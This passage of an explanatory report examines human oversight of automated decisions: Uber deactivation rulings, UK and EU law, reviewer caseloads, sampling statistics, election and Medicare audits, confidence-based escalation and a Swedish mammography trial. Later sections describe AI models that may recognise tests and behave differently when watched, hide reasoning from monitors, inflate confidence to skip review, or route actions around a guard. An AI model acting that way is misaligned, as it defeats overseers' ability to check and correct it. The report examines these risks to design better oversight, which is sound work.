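In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view, ruling that the deactivations of three of the four drivers were solely automated and broke Article 22. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced these decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the manual investigations by its team in Kraków were much more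 than "a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really taken part. An interview gives the company a chance to learn information the software lacks, though it doesn't prove that the interviewer had an open mind.

Requiring two people to agree to a deactivation can help if they judge independently. If each would catch 60% of wrongful deactivations and either can block one, together they would catch 84%. If both trust the same fraud signal, the second person adds nothing. After the appeal ruling, a company that relies on such a team should be able to show what its members read, when they disagreed and what they did to hear the affected person's side.

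In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber is appealing and says it never automated permanent deactivations.

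Uber also told Reuters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Uber was arguing that the fine was disproportionate, but with so few cases, caseload was probably no obstacle to reviewing those decisions. One employee could have spent an hour on each driver and finished in 21 six-hour days. There may have been far more temporary fraud suspensions.

### Britain allows automation and asks for safeguards

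Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rule on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as a shift from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people about them, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

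Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, the ICO expects the people involved to have the training to understand the system, the authority to change its decision and the discretion to use that authority. They should also take the relevant data into account and act before the decision takes effect. The company should keep a record of what they did.

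The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person. Checking a few decisions isn't enough, because nobody has looked at the rest. Designing the system isn't enough either, because the designers finish their work long before any individual's case comes up. Spot checks also don't count as human intervention, because the person affected must be able to start the review.

*Meaningful human involvement* compares this standard with real hiring. The ICO reports that most employers believed their recruitment software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The evidence it saw suggested that the software was often deciding alone, because managers with many applications concentrated on the best scores and were unlikely to read low-scoring candidates' answers.

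In one of the ICO's case studies, software rates job candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but looks at the green candidates first, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made the final click. Two applicants for the same job may therefore receive different kinds of decision, and the red-rated applicant, who most needs a second opinion, is less likely to get one.

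A conscientious manager might do this for lack of time. Reading 1,000 applications for five minutes each takes about 83 hours, and a manager with six hours can read only 72. Choosing the 72 with the best scores is a sensible way to find someone to hire, but it is likely to miss good candidates whom the software has underrated, because their applications go unread.

The ICO lets employers choose between meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate and automated decisions with the required safeguards. Employers therefore have less reason to pretend that a person decides. An EU company without an exception needs a real reviewer to act lawfully, whereas a British one can often admit that software decides and pay for a proper complaints process instead. Applicants then know that software makes the decision, but those who never complain lose whatever protection an earlier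 review might have given them.

The ICO published the guidance as a draft in March 2026. Edwin Coe, a London law firm, expected a final version later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

### What is changing in EU law

The EU may also relax its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to PPC Land, the package would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, and would make clear that they may do so even when a person could have decided instead.

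The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were more cautious. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise text that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But the text would make the exception for contracts easier to use. A bank with plenty of loan officers, for example, could claim that automation is necessary for a contract without showing that only software could make the decision.

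EU governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council and the European Parliament must approve the same text before Article 22 can change.

Outside data protection law, the EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under a separate article, organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

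Being aware of automation bias is a modest safeguard. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, participants with the biased AI received an explicit warning, but their choices still shifted in its direction. The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A game's chat filter isn't on the high-risk list.

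The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps such as Uber, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks, half the time the ICO allows.

The directive also makes it safer for reviewers to overrule the software. Platforms must give the people who oversee it the authority to override it, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. These rules would protect an Uber employee who refuses to confirm a deactivation, but not a moderator who lifts a player's ban.

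### How many cases may one reviewer have?

None of these laws sets a maximum number of cases per reviewer. The Platform Work Directive comes closest by requiring platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight, but it doesn't define "sufficient". For some systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, the AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't limit how many matches each person may review.

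The duty to consider the relevant data may still imply a limit on volume. If reading a banned player's file takes five minutes, the online world's 20 reviewers can meet that duty for at most 1,440 bans a day. If the company has them confirm 3,000, they have an average of 2.4 minutes per ban. A regulator could argue that most of those bans are solely automated, whatever authority and training the reviewers have. But the regulator would have to establish how long a proper review takes, and the company would probably say that its staff work quickly.

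In the United States, federal rules limit the volume of similar work. A laboratory worker may screen no more than 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours, which leaves just under five minutes per slide over an eight-hour day. Like moderators, these workers search mostly normal cases for rare abnormal ones, and a tired worker's mistakes may stay hidden for years.

A single limit for every automated system would make less sense, because a photograph may take seconds to judge and a benefit claim an hour. Instead of setting a different number for each kind of decision, lawmakers could require companies to work out a safe caseload, test it with seeded errors and show inspectors the results. A limit would also be expensive. The online world would have to hire about 22 more moderators to spend five minutes on every ban, or persuade a regulator that its bans qualify for an exception.

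Without a limit or a test, a company can meet the formal requirements by appointing a qualified person and giving them an impossible workload. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that oversight rules can even make flawed systems look legitimate. The ICO's recruitment findings show that regulators can sometimes tell when oversight is only a formality, but only by looking at how each employer's managers work.

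### Is a hearing worth having if it changes little?

So far this assessment has judged reviewers by the errors they correct, but many defenders of Article 22 also value the hearing itself. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, connects the article with human dignity because it protects people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. On this view, someone who loses an account or a loan should be able to explain themselves to a person who must listen and answer, even if the decision turns out to be right.

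In the online world, about 148 of the 160 players who ask for a review each day were rightly banned. Hearing their cases at 20 minutes each takes about 49 hours and corrects no wrongful bans. If correcting errors were the only goal, it would make sense to spend less time on these cases. But a hearing may also have value in itself, because players learn why they were banned and get a chance to answer, as even a guilty defendant does in court.

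A hearing shows respect only if the listener might change their mind, so this argument doesn't justify having an employee read out a prepared refusal. It also supports intervention more than involvement, because a moderator who silently checks a file before confirming a ban may prevent a mistake but gives the player no voice. Uber interviewed the fourth driver before the decision, so involvement can include a hearing when there are few enough cases.

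In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider harm to society. Huq finds that none of them justifies such a right, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

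Part of Huq's case is easy to accept. A human decision doesn't guarantee a hearing. Cigna's doctors, for example, rejected patients' claims in 1.2 seconds. A right to a good machine would also help people who never complain. If the online world halved its error rate, it would wrongly ban 15 fewer players each day, and some of those spared would never have asked for a review.

But calibration is a property of many decisions taken together. If a well-calibrated system rates 3,000 players as 99% likely to have cheated, about 30 of them are innocent, and the score can't be used to tell which. One of them may have a younger brother who borrowed the account, which the company is unlikely to find out unless it lets the player explain.

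That is a good reason to hear the player, but software can also read an explanation and reopen a case. If software became better at this than people, accuracy would be a reason to let it handle complaints too. Anyone who still wanted a person to do it would have to argue that people are owed an answer from someone who can understand what the decision means to them and take responsibility for it.

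## Can careful review of a sample replace review of everything?

The online world's 20 reviewers can spend five minutes on each of 1,440 decisions a day. If those decisions are chosen at random, the reviewers can both correct the mistakes they find and estimate how often the machine errs across all one million decisions. The company can then act if the estimated error rate is too high. Factories also test light bulbs by sampling, because a bulb that has been run until it fails can't be sold.

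Reviewing a sample does not help most of the people who receive wrong decisions. In a week the machine makes seven million decisions, of which 70,000 are wrong, and the reviewers see about 101 of those. The other 69,900 or so stand unless the company does something more. Britain's data protection regulator does not count spot checks as human involvement, for much the same reason.

### What ten thousand reviews can establish

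A randomly drawn decision is right with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1%, the chance is 63% with 100 reviews and 95% with 300.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when reviewers find no errors. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of an error-free sample, to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in a day's 1,440 reviews, the company can have 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.21%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one day in 20 would produce an error-free sample.

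When reviewers do find errors, the share of errors in the sample is the estimate, and its 95% margin is about:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the error rate is 1%, one day's reviews would let the company estimate it to within about half a percentage point. A week's 10,080 reviews would narrow that margin to about 0.2 points, so the company would know that the rate lies between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. Halving the weekly margin would take four weeks of reviews.

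This formula doesn't include the number of decisions the machine makes, so ten thousand reviews measure a 1% error rate equally well whether it makes a million decisions a day or handles Roblox's 6.1 billion messages. Reviewers can therefore still measure the error rate when there are too many decisions to check one by one.

A daily count also makes it easier to notice that a machine has got worse, which most participants in the heart-sound experiment failed to do. If the online world's error rate doubled overnight from 1% to 2%, the reviewers' combined daily count would rise from about 14 errors to about 29, too large a jump to blame on chance. No single reviewer would notice the change, because each one's count would rise from less than one a day to between one and two.

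### Faults too rare to meet

Reviewers need much larger samples to find rare faults. If a fault occurs in a proportion *p* of decisions, the rule of three says they need to review about 3/*p* decisions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| How common the fault is | Reviews needed | Time at 1,440 reviews a day | Cases of the fault in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | a fifth of a day | about 2,080 |
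| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 21 days | about 2,080 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 5.7 years | about 2,080 |

The last column is the same in every row because the reviewers see one decision in 694, however rare the fault. The company can tolerate 2,080 blocked jokes before anyone notices the pattern, but not 2,080 cases of a predator arranging to meet a child, the one-in-a-million error in the cost example. Random sampling can lower the figure only if reviewers check a larger share of the decisions, which brings back the staffing problem.

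Finding one case can help many people if the company looks for others like it. Suppose a reviewer finds that the filter removed "shoot" from a conversation about basketball. The company can search for every removal triggered by that word in a sports game, which may turn up thousands of people outside the sample, and restore all their messages. This works for faults with a recognisable cause, but not for misjudgements that have nothing in common.

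### Small groups and severe decisions

A sample large enough to measure the error rate across all messages may be far too small to measure it for one group. Suppose 1% of messages are in a minority language and the machine gets 5% of them wrong. A week's sample would contain about 101 of these messages and perhaps five errors. That result is consistent with any error rate from about 2% to 11%, so the company couldn't tell whether players who use that language were slightly worse off than other players or ten times worse off.

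The company can solve this by sampling each group separately. If it devotes 2,000 of its 10,080 weekly reviews to the minority language, it can measure that group's 5% error rate to within about one percentage point. The other 8,080 reviews still measure the error rate for everyone else to within about 0.2 points, almost as precisely as before. To estimate the overall rate, the company must then weight each result by the group's true size. Combining the samples without weighting would give an error rate of about 1.8% when the true figure is 1%.

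Severe decisions should get the same treatment. The online world issues 21,000 permanent bans a week, and a random sample of all decisions would include about 30 of them. If 1% of bans are wrong, there is a 74% chance that those 30 include no wrongful ban. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that a fixed number of reviews gives the most precise overall estimate when each group's share is proportional to its size multiplied by how much its cases vary. If bans and other decisions are wrong equally often but a wrongful ban does 100 times as much harm, the most precise estimate of total harm comes from devoting about 23% of reviews to bans, or some 2,330 a week instead of 30.

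None of this helps a group that the company hasn't thought to sample separately. The company can sample by language only if it records each player's language, and its data may not show which players share a dialect or a disability.

### When the reviewers are wrong too

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error and never object to a right decision. Real reviewers do neither, but the company can correct for this if it knows their catch rate and false refusal rate. Rearranging the formula for the veto rate gives the error rate:

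*p* = (*v* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors (*h*) and wrongly refuse 1% of right decisions (*f*). If they refuse 1.79% of the sample, the error rate is (1.79 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 1%. Using the refusal rate as the error rate would nearly double it. If reviewers rubber-stamp decisions, *h* equals *f* and the formula divides by zero, because their refusals contain no information about the machine.

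When errors are rare, the correction is sensitive to small mistakes about the reviewers. If their false refusal rate is really 1.5% and not 1%, the same 1.79% veto rate implies an error rate of only 0.37%. Overestimating the false refusal rate by half a percentage point would hide almost two-thirds of the machine's errors, and underestimating it would count errors that never happened.

Having a second person check every refusal is safer. The week's sample produces about 180 refusals, which take 15 hours to check at five minutes each. If the second check confirms 81 as real errors, that is 0.8% of the sample, and dividing by the 80% catch rate gives an estimated error rate of 1%. The company still needs seeded errors to measure the catch rate, but an imprecise figure now distorts the estimate less. A true catch rate anywhere from 70% to 90% would put the estimate between about 0.9% and 1.1%.

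### Election audits that can end in a full count

Election officials in several American states use samples to check voting machines that nobody could supervise case by case. After the machines count the paper ballots, officials draw some at random and read them by eye. In a risk-limiting audit, they keep drawing until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count settles the outcome. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported winner lost. Colorado held the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

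The formula for drawing at least one error shows why the sample can be so small. Let *m* be the winner's margin as a share of the ballots. One misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, by taking one from the true winner and giving it to the other candidate. So if the result is wrong, the machine must have misread at least *m*/2 of the ballots. By the rule of three, checking about 6/*m* ballots and finding no discrepancy brings the risk down to 5%.

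| Winner's margin | Ballots to check if all match |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 60 |
| 2% | about 300 |
| 0.2% | about 3,000 |

The methods in use require somewhat more, because they allow for small discrepancies. They also require a record of how the machine read each ballot. Without one, officials can only check whether the sample favours the winner, and in a close race that takes a far larger sample. When Georgia audited its 2020 presidential result, the margin was about a quarter of a percentage point and officials couldn't compare single ballots with the machine's readings, so they counted all of the roughly five million by hand. The count confirmed the winner and found several thousand ballots that counties had missed.

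Colorado's officials also roll ten-sided dice in public to start the random number generator that picks the ballots. They do this after the counties have committed to their results, so nobody can steer the draw towards ballots that will match. A company that audits its own AI has the same temptation to steer the sample and could use the same safeguard.

An election audit protects the overall result, so a voter whose ballot the machine misread has lost little if the right candidate won anyway. Moderation decisions affect players individually, and a wrongly banned player is not helped by most other bans being correct. A company can still use the procedure, but it has to choose a claim about the whole batch to test, such as "no more than 1% of today's bans are wrong", and accept that a batch can pass with 30 wrongful bans in it.

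### Medicare's yearly audit

Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older and disabled people, pays about a billion claims a year in its traditional programme, too many to check against patients' records. Each year, reviewers for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, draw a random sample of claims, obtain the medical records and check whether each payment followed the rules. According to a CMS manual reproduced by AAPC, a medical coding organisation, the findings apply to all the claims because the sample is random and statistically valid.

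CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the improper payment rate at 6.55% of spending, or $28.83 billion, down from 7.66% the year before. Most improper payments across the agency's programmes had too little paperwork for a reviewer to tell whether the payment was right, so the rate is not a measure of fraud. Auditors of an AI system would likewise have to decide whether to count a ban as an error when no chat log survives. Doing so gives the company a reason to keep better records, but it may also make the system look less accurate than it is.

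The national figure hides large differences. *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025* (Ciolek, 2026) reports a rate of 11.8% for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation. These facilities received about 8% of the money but accounted for about 15% of the improper payments. The legal compliance threshold of 10% applies only to the programme as a whole, so traditional Medicare passed for the ninth year running, even though skilled nursing facilities would have failed on their own.

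A failure would also have had mild consequences. An agency over the threshold must explain to Congress how it will improve, but the payments stand. MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes one programme that measures the error rate and separate contractors that find and recover improper payments. CMS has removed language about fraud investigations from its instructions for the audit. The agency does look for the root causes of errors each year and plan corrections, and the government's payment accuracy website credits this work with the steady fall in the rate. That may be right, but the rate would also have fallen if providers had only learned to send fuller paperwork.

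Medicare also uses samples in a much harsher way, to reclaim money from individual providers. If contractors examine some of a provider's claims and find a sustained or high level of error, US law allows them to project the result onto all of that provider's claims and demand repayment of the estimated total overpayment. A clinic that overcharged on 30 of 100 sampled claims may then owe money on thousands that nobody read. Providers often dispute the statistics, understandably, since so much money depends on them.

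### Deciding beforehand what a bad sample leads to

Finding errors does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. Bureaucracy Times' *CMS Found Possible Errors in Medicaid Financial Data* (2026) summarises an inspector general's report on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, checked insurers' reports of how much of their income they had spent on care, and flagged 57 reports from 16 states as possibly inaccurate. It did nothing about them because it had no written procedure for following up. The officials who review what Medicaid pays insurers never received the findings.

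A sample restrains a machine only if failure has a consequence that the operator settled in advance. Suppose the online world holds each day's 3,000 permanent bans until reviewers have checked 300 of them at random, which takes 25 hours of work. If they find seven or more wrong, the company cancels the whole batch. With reviewers who judge every case correctly, the rule works like this:

| Share of the day's bans that are wrong | Wrongful bans | Chance that the batch fails |
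|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | about 3% |
| 2% | 60 | about 40% |
| 5% | 150 | over 99% |

Cancelling a batch is still a veto, but on 3,000 decisions at once. It has the same weakness as any veto, because the reviewers can't separate the good decisions from the bad. If the error rate is 5%, cancelling the batch spares 150 innocent players and lets 2,850 cheats and bullies keep their accounts. Under the gentler election approach, reviewers would read the remaining 2,700 cases in a failed batch, which would take 225 hours, or nearly two days' work for the entire staff. They could do that once a month but not every day, so a machine that failed daily would have to stop. The company could also suspend the machine and go back to an earlier version.

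The company will be tempted to avoid whichever consequence it picks. A manager facing 2,850 angry complaints about returning cheats may say the sample was unlucky and ask for another. If a failed batch gets a second sample, the chance of stopping a batch with a 2% error rate falls from about 40% to about 16%. The rule therefore needs to fix the number of samples, and someone other than the manager should have the power to enforce it. A consequence too drastic to carry out is worse than a modest one, because staff soon learn that it won't happen.

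### Machines that may recognise a test

A sample is representative only if the machine treats sampled cases like all the others. A simple text filter does, but a capable language model may behave differently when its situation looks like a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports on a test of whether a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved as intended. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test. Considering the possibility doesn't mean acting on it, but the institute also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

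An operator could try to spot this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that method is becoming less reliable. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A model with that ability could in principle suspect a test and adjust to it without showing this in its written reasoning, though the mathematics results don't show that any model does so. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

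The best safeguard against a model that behaves well only under review is to sample real decisions after the model has made them. A model may notice that a staged test is an imitation, but a ban it issued to a real player yesterday is a real case, and a random draw made today can't have influenced it. Since the model couldn't tell which decisions would be reviewed, it would have to be careful with all of them, as the company wants.

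Sample review works only if the sample is unpredictable. If the reviewers read only English and work only on weekdays, a model could learn that nobody checks Polish messages on a Sunday, especially if its developers train it on the reviewers' verdicts. If a decision can't be undone, the company has to hold it until after the sample is drawn, as with the batch of bans. If the AI is an agent that carries out long tasks, reviewers should work from logs that the platform records, because the agent's own summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

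Reviewing a sample of past decisions still gives little protection against misconduct that is rare or hasn't happened yet. If a model misbehaved in one decision out of 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 decisions, which would take seven months, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it misbehaved only in some future situation, such as after gaining access to players' payment details, no sample of past decisions would contain an example. To find out beforehand, an operator has to stage that situation, and the model may detect that it is staged.

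## Can people see only the cases that need them?

Random sampling measures how often a machine errs, but the machine was right in 99 of every 100 sampled cases that the online world's reviewers see. Escalation is meant to use the same hours of review on decisions that are more likely to be wrong, or more harmful if they are. A case can reach a person because the machine's reported confidence is low, because a fixed rule requires human review of severe decisions (every permanent ban, for example), or because somebody complains.

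### When a machine should hand over a case

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may decline to answer. His approach assigns a fixed penalty to each referral. If that penalty is 5% of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 95% confident. A later method, selective classification, limits the share of cases the machine may leave undecided. With 20 reviewers spending half a minute on each case, the online world could set that limit at 1.44% and refer the 14,400 least certain decisions each day.

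Unlike these two methods, a third approach, learning to defer, considers whether a person would do any better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that if the only goal is to minimize errors, the machine should hand over a case when its own expected error is higher than the expert's. If the machine has a 30% chance of misreading a joke and a moderator has a 10% chance, the moderator should decide. If the moderator would be wrong 45% of the time, as people judging fake hotel reviews were, the machine should keep the case despite its own 30% chance of error.

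Mozannar and Sontag's framework also allows for the cost of consulting the expert. For a reviewer with a veto, let *q* be the chance that the machine is wrong about one particular case, *L* the harm a wrong decision does and *c* the cost of the reviewer's time. Reviewing the case leaves the errors that the reviewer misses and adds some false refusals. The machine should therefore hand it over if

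*q* × *L* > [*q* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *q*) × *f*] × *L* + *c*

With a catch rate of 60%, a false refusal rate of 1%, €50 of harm and a €0.20 review, this holds when *q* is above about 2.3%. A moderator should then see every decision where the machine's confidence is below 97.7%. If more than 14,400 cases a day qualify, the company must hire more people or limit review to the cases where it gains the most.

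This threshold can be much lower when an error could cause severe harm. Suppose that wrongly allowing a message could let a predator meet a child, a harm valued earlier at €1,000,000, while wrongly blocking it would still do €50 of harm. Review is then worth its cost if the chance of error is above about one in 860,000. Confidence scores are unlikely to be accurate for probabilities that small, so a fixed rule that sends every such conversation to a person is safer.

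Fixed rules use up reviewers' time quickly, though. Reviewing the 10,000 daily conversations between children and adults they don't know would take 83 of the reviewers' 120 hours, leaving time for only 4,400 uncertain cases. People can also get around a rule. If a person must review every permanent ban, a manager in a hurry could have the machine issue ten-year bans instead.

Mozannar and Sontag also explain why it can be a mistake to build the machine first and decide later which cases it should hand over to people. In their example, an expert judges the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple machine trained on both groups does badly on each, but if developers train it together with the rule for deferring, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. The online world could gain little from this, because its machine has to decide more than 98% of cases,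 whatever its moderators are good at.

### What a confidence score has to mean

The rule for handing over a case works only if *q* is roughly right. A machine is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Suppose the online world's machine reports 99% confidence in its decisions about messages in a minority language but gets 5% of them wrong. The true chance of error is more than twice the 2.3% threshold, but the rule would leave these decisions unreviewed because the stated chance is only 1%.

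Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A machine that is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence in every decision is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to find the errors. Escalation also needs scores that are lower for wrong decisions than for right ones. If the company only wants to pick out the 14,400 most doubtful cases, it needs only the ranking. It needs calibrated scores to decide whether a case is worth the cost of review, or whether to review a doubtful joke before a slightly less doubtful threat.

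The company can test calibration by reviewing a random sample of decisions, grouping them by stated confidence, and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. It has to repeat the test as slang changes. It also has to test each language separately, because overconfidence in one language can cancel out underconfidence in another when the results are combined.

### The same reviewers with better cases

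Suppose the reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, however the company picks the cases. Suppose also that the 14,400 least certain decisions include 4,000 of the day's 10,000 errors.

| | 14,400 random cases | 14,400 least certain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among them | 144 (1%) | 4,000 (28%) |
| Wrong decisions stopped | about 86 | 2,400 |
| Right decisions refused, if *f* is 1% | about 143 | 104 |
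| Errors left at the end of the day | about 10,057 | about 7,704 |

Reviewers given random cases do slightly more harm than good, because they see many right decisions and refuse some by mistake. When the same people, working at the same speed, review the least certain cases instead, they remove nearly a quarter of the machine's errors.

Holding the catch rate at 60% may understate the benefit. A reviewer who checks 120 random cases an hour sees about one error, while one who checks the least certain cases sees about 33. People searching images miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common, so reviewers who see the least certain cases may well stay more alert. They also have more reason to look closely, since each check prevents about €8.33 of harm on average instead of €0.30.

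Harder cases could instead lower the catch rate, because a message ambiguous enough to confuse the machine may confuse the moderator too. False refusals may also become more common, although their rate would have to reach about 23% to cancel out the 2,400 errors stopped. Which effect is larger depends on the task, so the company would have to measure both rates again on the escalated cases.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

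The best evidence for escalation comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI rated each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to display the marks only after reading the images themselves.

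*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results a year later. It covers interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
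| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The fall in interval cancers, from about 93 to 82, could be due to chance. But the trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did, since the data are compatible with a rise of at most 18%. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

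The radiologists could see the risk scores before they read a scan. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to help them miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans, by making them expect cancer more often, and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. The radiologists clearly still made their own judgments, despite the danger that they would simply obey the score. The AI rated about 1% of scans as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of them.

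The trial tested a much milder form of escalation than online moderation needs, because at least one radiologist read every scan and a low score only removed the second reader. A moderation company would need about 1,390 moderators on duty to give every case even one reader. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from assigning more radiologists to risky scans and how much came from marking suspicious areas, because every woman in the AI group with a high-scoring scan got both.

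### Errors made with confidence

Of the online world's 10,000 daily errors, 6,000 are among the 985,600 decisions that the machine makes with the most confidence. Escalation by confidence will never show reviewers any of these errors. If a groomer's message contains none of the words a filter associates with danger, the filter may wrongly classify it as harmless and be confident for the same reason. Decisions in this group look safe to skip because 99.4% of them are right.

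Breast screening gives some idea of how common such errors can be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions of an AI on past mammograms, including the version used in the Swedish trial. That version gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the cancers that most needed a second reader would therefore not have got one. Some of these may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan, so a second reader might not have found them all.

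A machine that learns from its reviewers may also keep making the same confident errors. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that platforms commonly remove posts whose predicted harm is above one fixed threshold, keep those below a lower one and send the rest to moderators. The machine therefore gets no correction on the posts it removes or keeps automatically. Lykouris and Weng propose reserving a place in the queue for posts whose review would teach the machine most. Random checks of cases that nobody escalated would also help, and they don't depend on the machine's estimate of what it has yet to learn.

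Escalation by confidence also lets the system under review determine which cases its reviewers see, as if an accountant could pick which files the auditor opens. A text filter has no motive to abuse this, but training can give a more capable model something like one. If developers reward a model for decisions that no reviewer overturns, it will earn more reward by reporting high confidence in doubtful cases, since those then skip review.

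The company can reduce this risk by having a separate program score the cases, or by basing its rules on facts the platform records itself, such as the players' ages. With AI agents, it must also make sure no action bypasses the check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes an open-source system in which a coding agent submits its actions to a guard, a program that either allows them or sends them to a person. The system relies on the agent to submit them. Turan argues that the only sure way to prevent a bypass is to give the agent no direct access to files, networks or other tools, so every action has to go through the guard.

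### When more escalation lowers safety

Escalating more cases to catch confident errors can backfire if it tires the reviewers. Turan simulated this problem with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model gave most of the actions a risk score, and the guard escalated those above a threshold.

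A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it without review or if a tired reviewer approves it. Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance falls to 50% after 50 reviews and reaches the minimum after 65.

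| Capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

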